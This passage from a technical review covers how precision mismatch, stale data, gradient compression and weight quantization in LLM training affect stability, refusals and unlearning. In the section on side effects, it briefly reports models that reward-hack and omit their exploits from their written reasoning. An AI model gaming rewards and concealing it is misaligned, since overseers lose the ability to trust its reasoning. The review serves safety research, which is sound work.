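The weights may also have changed since the inference engine wrote the answer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* separates the two effects:

π_new / μ_old = (π_new / π_old) · (π_old / μ_old)

The factor π_new / π_old measures how much training has changed the model since it wrote the answer, and π_old / μ_old measures how much the two programs' probabilities differ when both use the same old weights.

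Common algorithms use clipping to limit how far the model moves. One of them, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and uses each answer's score relative to the group average as its advantage. Once an update has made a token about 20% more probable, clipping stops the update from raising that probability further, but it doesn't correct the disagreement between the programs.

*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposed truncated importance sampling for this problem. The method multiplies the update by π_old / μ_old but caps that ratio at a constant. With a cap of 3, a ratio of 50 counts as 3. The cap keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the update but introduces some bias. A related method, masking, discards tokens or whole answers whose ratio is too high.

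### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argued that the root cause is BF16, which rounds numbers eight times more coarsely than FP16, and that such corrections treat only a symptom. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write 32 answers to each question in a set of competition math problems, and then recomputed the answers' probabilities in the training program. The mismatch between the two programs' probabilities for whole answers grew with answer length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because the format made little difference to the model's scores. On the AIME 2024 competition, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer, the model scored 29.9% in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16.

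They then trained the model on 1,460 math questions that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. Each batch had 64 questions with 8 answers each. They used two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, to rule out a bug in one codebase.

| Formats and method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO without correction | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
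| BF16, GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with masking of whole answers | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 in both programs | 99% | Stable |

The best BF16 run scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered in FP16. Training in BF16 while generating in FP32 was also stable, but generation was almost three times slower. FP16 runs were more stable or learned faster with a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and with LoRA. All the training was on mathematics.

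These results leave open whether coarse rounding is harmful in itself or only because it creates a mismatch between the training and inference programs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* helps answer this with VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training program bit for bit. Its developers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, and changed nothing else. With vLLM, the training reward rose at first but fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after update 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534, so the mismatch alone was enough to ruin a run. In a smaller model, combining truncated importance sampling with rejecting whole answers came close to VeXact's results, but the developers needed VeXact as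 a reference to know that the correction was working.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is a failure that develops during training, as noisy gradients move the model, rather than a fixed numerical error. It prevents this failure by adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) offers a way to connect the two views. It proposes that biased updates push the model toward spurious signals, which in turn widens the gap between the programs. Qi and colleagues also saw the gap grow before each collapse. In such a feedback loop, exact agreement and smaller steps would both help. The VeXact result is the stronger evidence about what causes the instability, because that experiment removed the disagreement without changing the learning rate.

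FP16's drawback is its narrow range. The smallest number it stores at full precision is about 0.00006, and many gradients are smaller. Training programs therefore use loss scaling, which means they multiply the loss by a large factor such as 65,536 before the backward pass, enlarging every gradient equally, and divide the gradients by the same factor before the optimizer step. A gradient of 0.00000001, which FP16 would round to zero, becomes 0.00066. If the factor is too large, some values exceed FP16's maximum, so the program has to check for overflow on every machine before each step. BF16 became popular because it avoids loss scaling and these overflow checks. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that overflow could make FP16 harder to use in extremely large models.

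### A reward for short answers

Higher precision in only one of the programs can make matters worse. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes how the company's engineers found this while testing new code in TRL, its reinforcement learning library. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on a trivial task where the reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer. The best strategy is to stop at once, and any working algorithm should find it within a few updates. But with the default setup, which trained in FP32 and generated in BF16, the answers were still almost 100 tokens long after 100 updates.

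| Stored weights | Training arithmetic | Generation | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |

The run entirely in BF16 failed because the stored weights were too coarse to register such small updates. The engineers traced the FP32–BF16 run's failure to clipping instead. Suppose a token's log-probability is 0.25 higher in the training program than in the generator. The ratio of the two probabilities is then e^0.25 ≈ 1.28, so the algorithm stops reinforcing the token as if training had already made it 28% more probable, even though the model hasn't changed. The engineers call this phantom clipping. By the third update, the algorithm clipped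 13.5% of tokens in the FP32–BF16 run, compared with 1.0% in a run with matched arithmetic.

Two tests strongly support phantom clipping as the explanation in this setup. The model learned the task when clipping was switched off and the precision gap was left in place. It also learned when training stayed in FP32 but the gap was removed from the ratio. However, phantom clipping can't explain the collapses that Qi and colleagues saw. In their version of GRPO, the training program computes both probabilities in the clipped ratio, so a gap between the training and inference programs can't trigger clipping directly.

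### FP8 in one program or both

FP8 speeds up generation but adds much larger rounding errors than BF16. Xi and colleagues found that generating in FP8 and training in BF16 worked as well as using BF16 for both when answers stayed below 4,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens the results diverged, as one would expect if the mismatch between generation and training compounds with length. LMSYS found that the mismatch in this mixed setup also grew with model size, in mixture-of-experts models from 30 billion to a trillion parameters.

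One remedy for the mismatch is to make the training program less precise too. LMSYS tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model by rounding the numbers in the training program's forward pass to FP8 and back, while still doing the arithmetic in BF16. This reduced the mismatch about as much as training fully in FP8, so most of the benefit came from having the same rounding errors in both programs.

NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after 4,000 updates on math problems in different number formats. The model reached 61.6% with BF16 for both generation and training, 58.6% with FP8 for generation only, and 61.3% with FP8 for both. The all-FP8 system processed at least 15% more tokens per second than BF16. Importance sampling closed the remaining accuracy gap for the all-FP8 system, but not when only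 generation used FP8. The numerical disagreement between generation and training was still smallest when both used BF16.

NVIDIA also averages e^|gap| over all tokens, where the gap is the difference in log-probability, and as a rule of thumb considers averages up to about 1.03 to 1.05 acceptable without further correction. The average gap of 0.076 in Hugging Face's failing run corresponds to at least 1.08 on this measure.

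FP8 also makes the updates less exact, so agreement between the programs is not sufficient. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), plain FP8 training lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on eight math and reasoning tests by 11.5 points when all the numbers in a matrix shared one scale factor, and by 3.5 points when each small block of numbers had its own. NVIDIA's recipe also uses a separate scale factor for each block.

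Rounding the KV cache to FP8 during generation failed in one project and worked in another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tried it on Qwen3-14B and found that about 40% of tokens differed from those of the unrounded model. The KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities, was 7.61 per token, while the project's own limit was 0.05. Generation was also 3% slower. NVIDIA rounded both the cache and the attention computation in Qwen3-8B-Base and, with truncated importance sampling, matched BF16 accuracy. It recalculated the scale factors after every update, because scales that suit the old weights may not suit the new ones. Poor scale factors are a more likely cause of a divergence as large as 7.61 than ordinary rounding, although the two projects also used different models and software.

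### Data from an older copy of the model

Some answers take much longer to generate than others, so a system that waits for all of them leaves GPUs idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting the inference engine keep generating answers while the training program updates the weights, so the model is trained on answers from an older version of itself. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that answers go stale both while they are being generated and while they wait for the training program. In some systems, a single answer contains text from several versions of the model.

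Stale answers cause the same kind of error as numerical mismatch because both move the importance ratio away from 1. In *COPC* (2026), the ratio for asynchronous training is the current model's probability divided by the older copy's. Clipping was designed for gaps between the current model and an older copy, and it helps more with stale data than with numerical mismatch.

How much staleness a run can tolerate depends on the algorithm. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with three algorithms and found that accuracy fell with all three when updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) found that staler data made training less stable and the model's answers less varied. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), however, reused answers for as many as 1,024 updates. With the usual clipping range, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving early, but a much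 wider range restored the strong early learning. The paper argues that old answers remain useful and that most of the instability comes from updates that lower the probability of bad answers the current model would hardly ever write.

Rounding can make data stale even when the system copies the weights to the inference engine after every update. Training programs usually keep the weights in FP32 and send a BF16 copy, and most updates are too small to change the rounded values. Gao and Gao found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copied weights changed per update in Qwen3-1.7B, so the inference engine was in effect 50 to 150 updates behind. The usual monitoring doesn't detect this because it compares the training program with the inference engine after the same rounding. The gap it measures stayed near 0.01 per token, while the gap between the FP32 weights and the BF16 copy grew to between 0.10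 and 0.45.

Because of this lag, the BF16 copy and the FP32 weights it came from can also perform very differently. In one run, the BF16 copy solved 59.8% of the problems on HumanEval+, a programming test, and the FP32 weights solved 9.1%. In 5 of 9 such runs, the two scores differed by at least 12 points at some stage, and in 2 of those they still did at the end. When Gao and Gao converted one set of saved weights to two formats, the BF16 version scored 58.5% and the FP16 version 16.5%. Training with a BF16 copy and releasing the model in FP16 is therefore very different from using FP16 throughout training. A team that trained with a BF16 copy could run its safety tests on that copy and then release an FP16 model that behaves differently.

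Gao and Gao fixed the problem by rounding the copy stochastically and computing the training loss on that same copy. The two sets of weights then stayed within 3 points of each other. On a set of logic puzzles where ordinary rounding led to a collapse, average final accuracy rose from 33% to 57%. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, often with a single run.

### Refusals, honesty and readable reasoning

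Most of these experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics, logic or programming problems. No published experiment appears to compare refusals or honesty after training with and without a mismatch, so any effect on either can only be inferred.

Short refusals seem less exposed than long reasoning. With a gap of 0.001 per token, the ratio for a 100-token refusal can't exceed about 1.1, even if every gap has the same sign. Refusals that follow thousands of tokens of reasoning have less protection. Hugging Face also found that the gap was about 50 times larger for very improbable tokens than for common ones, so borderline requests are more exposed than clear ones.

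A run that earns a good reward while its updates are slightly biased is a bigger safety concern than a collapsed run, which is easy to notice and discard. In the VeXact comparison, a standard measure of how far the model had moved looked normal for the first 700 updates of one GRPO run, although the reward was already falling. In a run that rewards only mathematics, even the reward wouldn't show a gradual change in refusals.

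Whether data is on-policy also matters more generally, because a model that learns only from its own answers can't reinforce behavior it never produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) argues that safety training can act as a buffer against harmful behavior for this reason. In one of its environments, two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to exploit users harmfully, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. The direction of the effect depended on the environment's design. Off-policy data could weaken the buffer by adding answers the current model wouldn't write. But a copy of the model that is a few updates old has had the same safety training, so it would seldom write harmful answers either.

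The closest experimental evidence is mildly reassuring. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, which the paper attributed to on-policy data. The tests of forgetting included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Supervised training still caused forgetting when the model wrote the training answers before training began, but substantially less when it wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. Slightly stale data may therefore protect existing behavior nearly as well as fresh data. However, the paper averaged the safety results with those on other tasks, and it varied the age of the data in supervised training, not in asynchronous reinforcement learning.

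Measures against instability can have side effects. One such measure, a KL penalty, lowers the reward when the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that two of four ways of applying it kept asynchronous training stable, while training without it was unstable. In preliminary experiments on reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the tests, Olmo-3-32b left its exploits out of its written reasoning more often when training included a KL penalty. Qwen-2.5-32b often left them out even without the penalty, and did so nearly 100% of the time with it.

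## Compressed gradients and infrequent synchronization

Machines that train one model together have to average their gradients before each update, or their copies of the model drift apart. If one machine's gradient for a weight is 0.8 and another's is 0.2, both apply 0.5. Each exchange involves a lot of data because a gradient contains one number for every weight. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. A full gradient for that model takes up 144 GB in 16-bit numbers, and sending it at the upload limit of 110 megabits per second would take almost three hours.

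### Ways to send less

Gradient quantization rounds every entry, often to 4 or 8 bits.

Top-k compression sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their positions. Lidin and colleagues split each weight matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and send 64 of the 4,096 entries in each block. Each value takes 2 bits and its position takes 12, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 in FP32, which matches the 146-fold compression they report. Han, Vargaftik and colleagues (2024) consider 16-bit gradients the fairer baseline in *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios*, and the compression relative to that baseline is 73-fold.

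PowerSGD approximates a gradient matrix M by the product of two thin matrices:

M ≈ P · Qᵀ

Each machine multiplies its gradients by a shared thin matrix Q. The machines average the results to get P, then use P to compute a better Q. They exchange only P and Q. GaLore uses a similar approximation to save memory rather than network traffic.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed exchanging data less often instead. Each machine starts from the same weights and trains alone for H steps, typically 500. The machines then average how far their weights have moved, and a second optimizer applies that average to the shared weights:

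average change = average over machines of [shared weights − machine's weights after H steps]

Every machine then starts the next round from the new shared weights.

| Method | Data sent per step for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix | What the other machines miss |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients | 33.6 MB | Nothing beyond ordinary rounding |
| 4-bit quantization | 8.4 MB | Small differences between entries |
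| Top-k, 64 of every 4,096 entries, 2-bit values | 0.46 MB | All the smaller entries |
| PowerSGD, rank 4 | 0.07 MB | Anything outside four directions |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 0.07 MB on average | What a machine has learned since the last exchange |

### Error feedback and rare examples

Error feedback keeps whatever a machine didn't send and adds it to the next gradient:

candidate = β · leftover + new gradient

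new leftover = candidate − what the machine sent

With β = 1, the machine keeps the whole leftover until it sends it.

Suppose a gradient has four entries, 0.9, 0.5, 0.04 and 0.03, which stay the same at every step, and the machine can send only two of them per step. The 0.04 comes only from rare safety examples. Plain top-k always sends 0.9 and 0.5, so the safety examples never change the third weight. With error feedback, the unsent third entry grows by 0.04 per step until it reaches 0.52 at step 13, when it exceeds 0.5 and the machine sends it.

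Some systems let the leftover decay. Lidin and colleagues use β = 0.95, which discards 5% of it each round. In the example, the system would then first send the safety entry at step 20, by which time more than a third of the accumulated signal would have decayed. It would never send an entry of 0.025 or less, because the leftover can't grow past 0.5.

The example probably overstates the risk for Covenant-72B, because each machine runs Adam for 30 steps before compressing anything. Adam scales updates so that a small but steady gradient moves a weight about as far as a large one. The example better fits systems that compress raw gradients.

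A delay of 13 steps hardly matters in a pre-training run with hundreds of thousands of updates. It could matter in a safety stage of 100 steps, because any gradient updates still unsent at the end never reach the model. Permanent loss is more serious than delay, and it happens when a system has no error feedback or lets unsent updates decay.

Leftovers also add up only if the rare examples push a weight in the same direction each time. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think they do. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts paired with refusals were concentrated in a few directions. The refusals caused part of this, since replacing helpful answers to harmless prompts with refusals raised a measure of concentration from 0.29 to 0.57, but the harmful prompts contributed too. PowerSGD might preserve such a consistent signal,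 but only if it stands out in a batch of mostly other text, and nobody appears to have tested this.

Top-k can also leave out whole parts of a network. According to *Time-Correlated Sparsification for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021), it discards gradients from later layers more often than those from early ones. Choosing entries block by block avoids this, because a share of every block is sent. The method in *Adaptive Gradient Sparsification for Efficient Federated Learning* (2020) instead guarantees each machine a minimum share of the combined gradient, which could help if a single machine held all the safety examples.

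### Effects on loss and test scores

Most experiments measure the loss or the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In Douillard and colleagues' main test, a 150-million-parameter model trained with DiLoCo on eight machines reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for standard training with the same amount of computation. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. Perplexity rose by only 2.1% when the machines held different kinds of text and each lost half of its updates at random.

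Other results are less favorable. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), standard training on two machines reached a perplexity of 34.13, while DiLoCo reached 35.35 when the machines synchronized every 128 steps and 36.37 when they synchronized every 512. With four machines, DiLoCo did slightly better than standard training at 128 steps and worse at 512. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the model copies drift further apart the longer they train separately, so their average becomes a worse approximation of the update that closely synchronized machines would have made.

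Strong compression can work if the method compensates for what it leaves out. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) combined DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges with top-k selection, 2-bit values and error feedback. Sending about 3% of the entries gave their 512-million-parameter model a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for standard training and 2.76 for DiLoCo without top-k. Sending less than 1% raised the loss to 2.79. In *SDP4Bit*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2024) report a negligible change in loss for larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They round gradients to 8 bits within a server and to 4 bits between servers, because rounding to 4 bits twice in a row visibly changed the loss.

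Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) shows how abruptly quality can fall as compression increases. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained without error feedback, reducing the exchanged updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but reducing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%.

The 4-bit run also shows why the average loss is a poor guide to any particular behavior. The loss hardly changed, but the score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, fell from 18.0 to 9.9. Part of the drop may be noise, since MMMU scores in the same paper ranged from 13.9 to 19.3 when the engineers changed only how they divided the model into pieces for sending. One run isn't enough to separate noise from the effect of compression, and a drop in refusals would be just as hard to interpret.

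Han and colleagues are skeptical of published claims about compression in general. They reviewed eight earlier systems and found that none had been compared with 16-bit gradients. They also warn that compression often lowers a model's final accuracy.

### Does the damage survive chat training?

Models learn most of their refusals after pre-training, so it matters whether a model pre-trained with infrequent synchronization can still learn new behavior normally. Two groups have reached opposite conclusions on this question.

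In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a 550-million-parameter model using nanochat, a compact program for training small chat models from scratch. They compared standard synchronization throughout, DiLoCo throughout, and DiLoCo for pre-training only. After pre-training, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, moderately below the standard model's 0.207. After chat training, the standard model scored 33.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the model trained with DiLoCo throughout scored 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve. Switching to standard training after pre-training didn't help, as that model scored 24.5%.

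Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo irreversibly changes a model's internal representations and harms its later "alignment", by which they mean its ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They did not test refusals.

Google DeepMind's engineers dispute the result. They gave identical post-training to three 5-billion-parameter models, each pre-trained on a trillion tokens.

| Pre-training | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
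|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated hardware failures | 18.3 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The DiLoCo models did worse on knowledge and better on math, with no general collapse. The engineers point out that the nanochat model was already worse before chat training, and that post-training doesn't close such gaps. Acker and colleagues describe the difference in pre-training loss, 0.15 to 0.20, as substantial. Sarfi and colleagues found a difference of only 0.07 between DiLoCo and standard training in a model of similar size. The nanochat result therefore seems more likely to come from one small, poorly tuned setup than from infrequent synchronization in general. The larger experiment makes a general inability to learn from chat training unlikely, but it provides little evidence about rare behaviors such as refusals.

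The same is true of Covenant-72B, the largest model here. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned it into a chat model and compared it with two conventionally trained models of similar size on 13 benchmarks, none of which measures refusals or bias. The chat model followed instructions better than both and scored between them on grade-school math, but the models also differed in their training data.

### Privacy and small groups

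Someone who intercepts a gradient can try to reconstruct the training examples behind it, an attack known as gradient inversion. In *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how compression affects this attack on a small image classifier. They scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the originals. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos, the average score was 0.345 with full gradients, 0.134 with PowerSGD at rank 50 and 0.004 at rank 1. With Top-k at the same compression levels, the average stayed below 0.03.

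Compression had much less effect on membership inference, in which an attacker uses the finished model to guess whether an example was in its training data. Success rates stayed about the same, except on one dataset with strong top-k compression. Both results can hold because compression can hide an image from an eavesdropper while the model still learns from it. But Li and colleagues tested only ten reconstructed images per setting, and they doubt that membership inference is sensitive enough to detect small leaks.

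These tests don't show whether compression harms small groups in the data, and average scores could easily miss such harm. If a group makes up 1% of the test examples and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points.

The closest work is older and indirect. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) examines how random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, affect how fairly a network treats different groups. Hardware and software also add randomness by changing the order in which numbers are added, but their effects are easy to misattribute. In *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks*, Pietrowski and Gajda (2021) reported that a network learned better on GPUs than on CPUs. They later retracted the paper because the difference disappeared in a second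 software library, which suggested a bug in the first.

### An experiment on refusals

There appears to be no published test of how gradient compression or infrequent synchronization affects refusals, bias or other alignment-relevant behavior. A fairly small experiment could measure these effects.

Researchers would fine-tune one pre-trained model many times on a mix in which refusals make up about half a percent of the examples, similar to the share CoCoNot supplies in the Olmo data. One version of the training would exchange full 16-bit gradients. The others would use 4-bit quantization, top-k with and without error feedback, PowerSGD or DiLoCo. All versions would use the same data in the same order and the same set of random seeds. Researchers would test each model on harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, a bias test, and a capability test as a control.

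Each version would need several runs. If refusal rates typically vary by 2 points from one seed to the next, five runs per version can reliably reveal only differences of about 3 points or more. Researchers should also compare models at equal training loss, since compression may simply slow all learning.

Two variations would help identify the cause of any difference. One raises the share of refusals from 0.1% to 5%. If compression loses rare signals, its effect should shrink as refusals become more common. The other adds a harmless skill that is just as rare, such as answering certain questions in an invented format. If compression weakens that skill as much as it weakens refusals, the problem affects rare data in general, not just safety. Repeating the main comparison in a second software library would guard against the kind of bug that misled Pietrowski and Gajda.

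Developers mostly use DiLoCo for pre-training, so a separate set of runs should compress gradients only during that stage and then give every model the same ordinary safety training. Covenant-72B's chat version is openly available, so anyone could measure its refusal rate now. But without an otherwise identical model trained on full gradients, they couldn't tell how much of that rate is due to compression.

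## Rounding a model's weights before deployment

Post-training quantization rounds a trained model's weights. It shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB in BF16 to about 4 GB at 4 bits, small enough for a laptop. Developers usually test the original for safety, but many people use a 4-bit copy. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that third parties often make such copies with a single command and that people usually check only whether a copy is still capable.

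### How a program rounds the weights

The program splits each weight matrix into small groups, often of 64 weights, and gives each group its own grid. In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, the largest weight in the group sets the distance between grid points:

step = largest absolute weight in the group / 2^(N − 1)

stored integer = weight / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

Here N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in magnitude is −0.08 and N is 4, the step is 0.08 / 8 = 0.01. A weight of 0.034 becomes the integer 3, and when the model runs, the program multiplies 3 by the step and gets 0.03. At 8 bits the step would be 0.000625, and the program would get 0.03375 for the same weight.

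One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group, so smaller groups give more accurate results. They also take more space, because the program has to store a scale for every group and, in some formats, an offset. The default 4-bit format in Kaya's tests uses 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 and 5.0 with groups of 32.

More elaborate methods run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which rounding errors matter most. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet to offset the error in the layer's output. AWQ finds weights that multiply large activations, scales them up before rounding, and scales the activations down to match. The product stays the same, but the rounding error on those weights becomes relatively smaller.

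GGUF is a file format rather than a rounding method. It comes from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and its rounding options range from Q8_0, with about 8 bits per weight, down to Q2_K, with nominally 2. Most of these options use extra bits for the parts of the network that seem most sensitive to rounding.

| 4-bit format | How it limits the damage | Calibration data | Bits per weight in Kaya's builds |
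|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | Separate grid for each group | No | 4.5 |
| GPTQ | Later weights offset earlier errors | Yes | 4.5 |
| AWQ | Enlarges important weights before rounding | Yes | 4.5 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | More bits for sensitive parts | Optional | 5.0 |

The name of a format is only a rough guide to its precision. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured an average of 2.8 bits per weight in a "2-bit" GGUF version of Qwen3.6-27B, with 2.1 in the largest layers, 3.6 in the attention layers and 4.5 in the output layer. The paper also points out that the calibration text is typically code and chat, which does not lead a quantizer to protect the weights that keep a model from expressing stereotypes.

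### Why a small update can get lost

Suppose the grid step is 0.01 and safety training moved a weight by 0.0005, from 0.0312 to 0.0317. Both values round to 0.03. A shift of this size changes the rounded value only if it crosses a rounding boundary. Boundaries are 0.01 apart, so the chance is 0.0005 / 0.01, or 5%. The other 95% of the time, the stored number is the same as it would have been without safety training. At 8 bits, with a step of 0.000625, the stored number would change 80% of the time.

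About 95% of the weights round to the same value they would have without the training. The rest move by a full 0.01, twenty times as far as training moved them, so the average change over many weights is still about 0.0005. But rounding replaces a small, coordinated change with scattered jumps. It also gives every weight an error of up to 0.005, ten times the size of the update, and a behavior survives if it is robust to that much noise.

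Unlearning often doesn't survive rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, applied six unlearning methods and then rounded the weights. One test scored how closely a model could continue a passage word for word, from 0 to 100. These are the results for the novels with one of the methods:

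| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained on the novels, then made to forget them | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Rounding can't give a model the text of a novel, as the last row confirms, so the unlearning must have hidden the text rather than removed it. Across all the methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ did no better than round-to-nearest at keeping that knowledge hidden. Plain versions of the methods, which weren't designed to preserve usefulness, held up better under rounding, but they had also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

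Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size of unlearning updates. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid harming other abilities. *QUAIL* (2026) supports this explanation with a count showing that more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after standard unlearning. Both papers overstate the effect by treating any change below a threshold as lost, since even a tiny change can move a weight across a nearby rounding boundary. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the failure to the shape of the loss. Forgetting depends on a few directions in which a small disturbance has a large effect, so rounding noise easily undoes it. The two explanations are compatible, because a small update can change behavior a lot only along directions where the model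 is sensitive.

Refusals should survive rounding better than unlearning does, because a model learns them from many more examples, in training that isn't designed to keep the weights close to their previous values. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much better they survive.

### Audits of refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether people can assume that a rounded model is safe if it still writes well. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format: six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, plus 34 GGUF, 5 AWQ and 6 GPTQ versions of them. Each one answered harmful requests from AdvBench and a set of ordinary questions. The quality measures included BERTScore, which rates how similar an answer is to a reference text. In nine of the rounded models, the refusal rate fell by at least 12 percentage points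 while quality held steady or rose.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
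| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models are in this table. The GGUF formats did much better. None of the six Q4_K_M models' refusal rates changed by more than 2.7 points, as measured using an AI judge.

The count depends on how refusals are measured. Kadadekar scored them with both text patterns and the AI judge, and for one version of Mistral 7B the two refusal rates differed by 65 points. By the judge's labels, the largest change for any model was 57 points, and no Q3_K_S model changed by more than 8.2, so that row of the table would miss the audit's 10-point cutoff. The largest drops are too big to be explained by the choice of measure. But an 8-point rise in BERTScore is odd, because rounding shouldn't improve a model, and it suggests that something else about the answers changed, such as their length or format.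 Kadadekar is an independent researcher who worked alone and without outside funding.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found more reassuring results. They tested nine chat models from six families in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six AI models judged about 322,000 responses. With 4-bit weights, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

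Temperature mainly affected how consistent the verdicts were. In vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of flipped decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even when average attack success changed only modestly. Larsen saw the same pattern in unquantized Llama 3.1 8B, where the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But a higher temperature isn't always riskier. In one case shown by Chen and colleagues, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat into an unsafe one. In Prasad and Pal's tests, rounding and higher temperature didn't reinforce each other, and together they mostly did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

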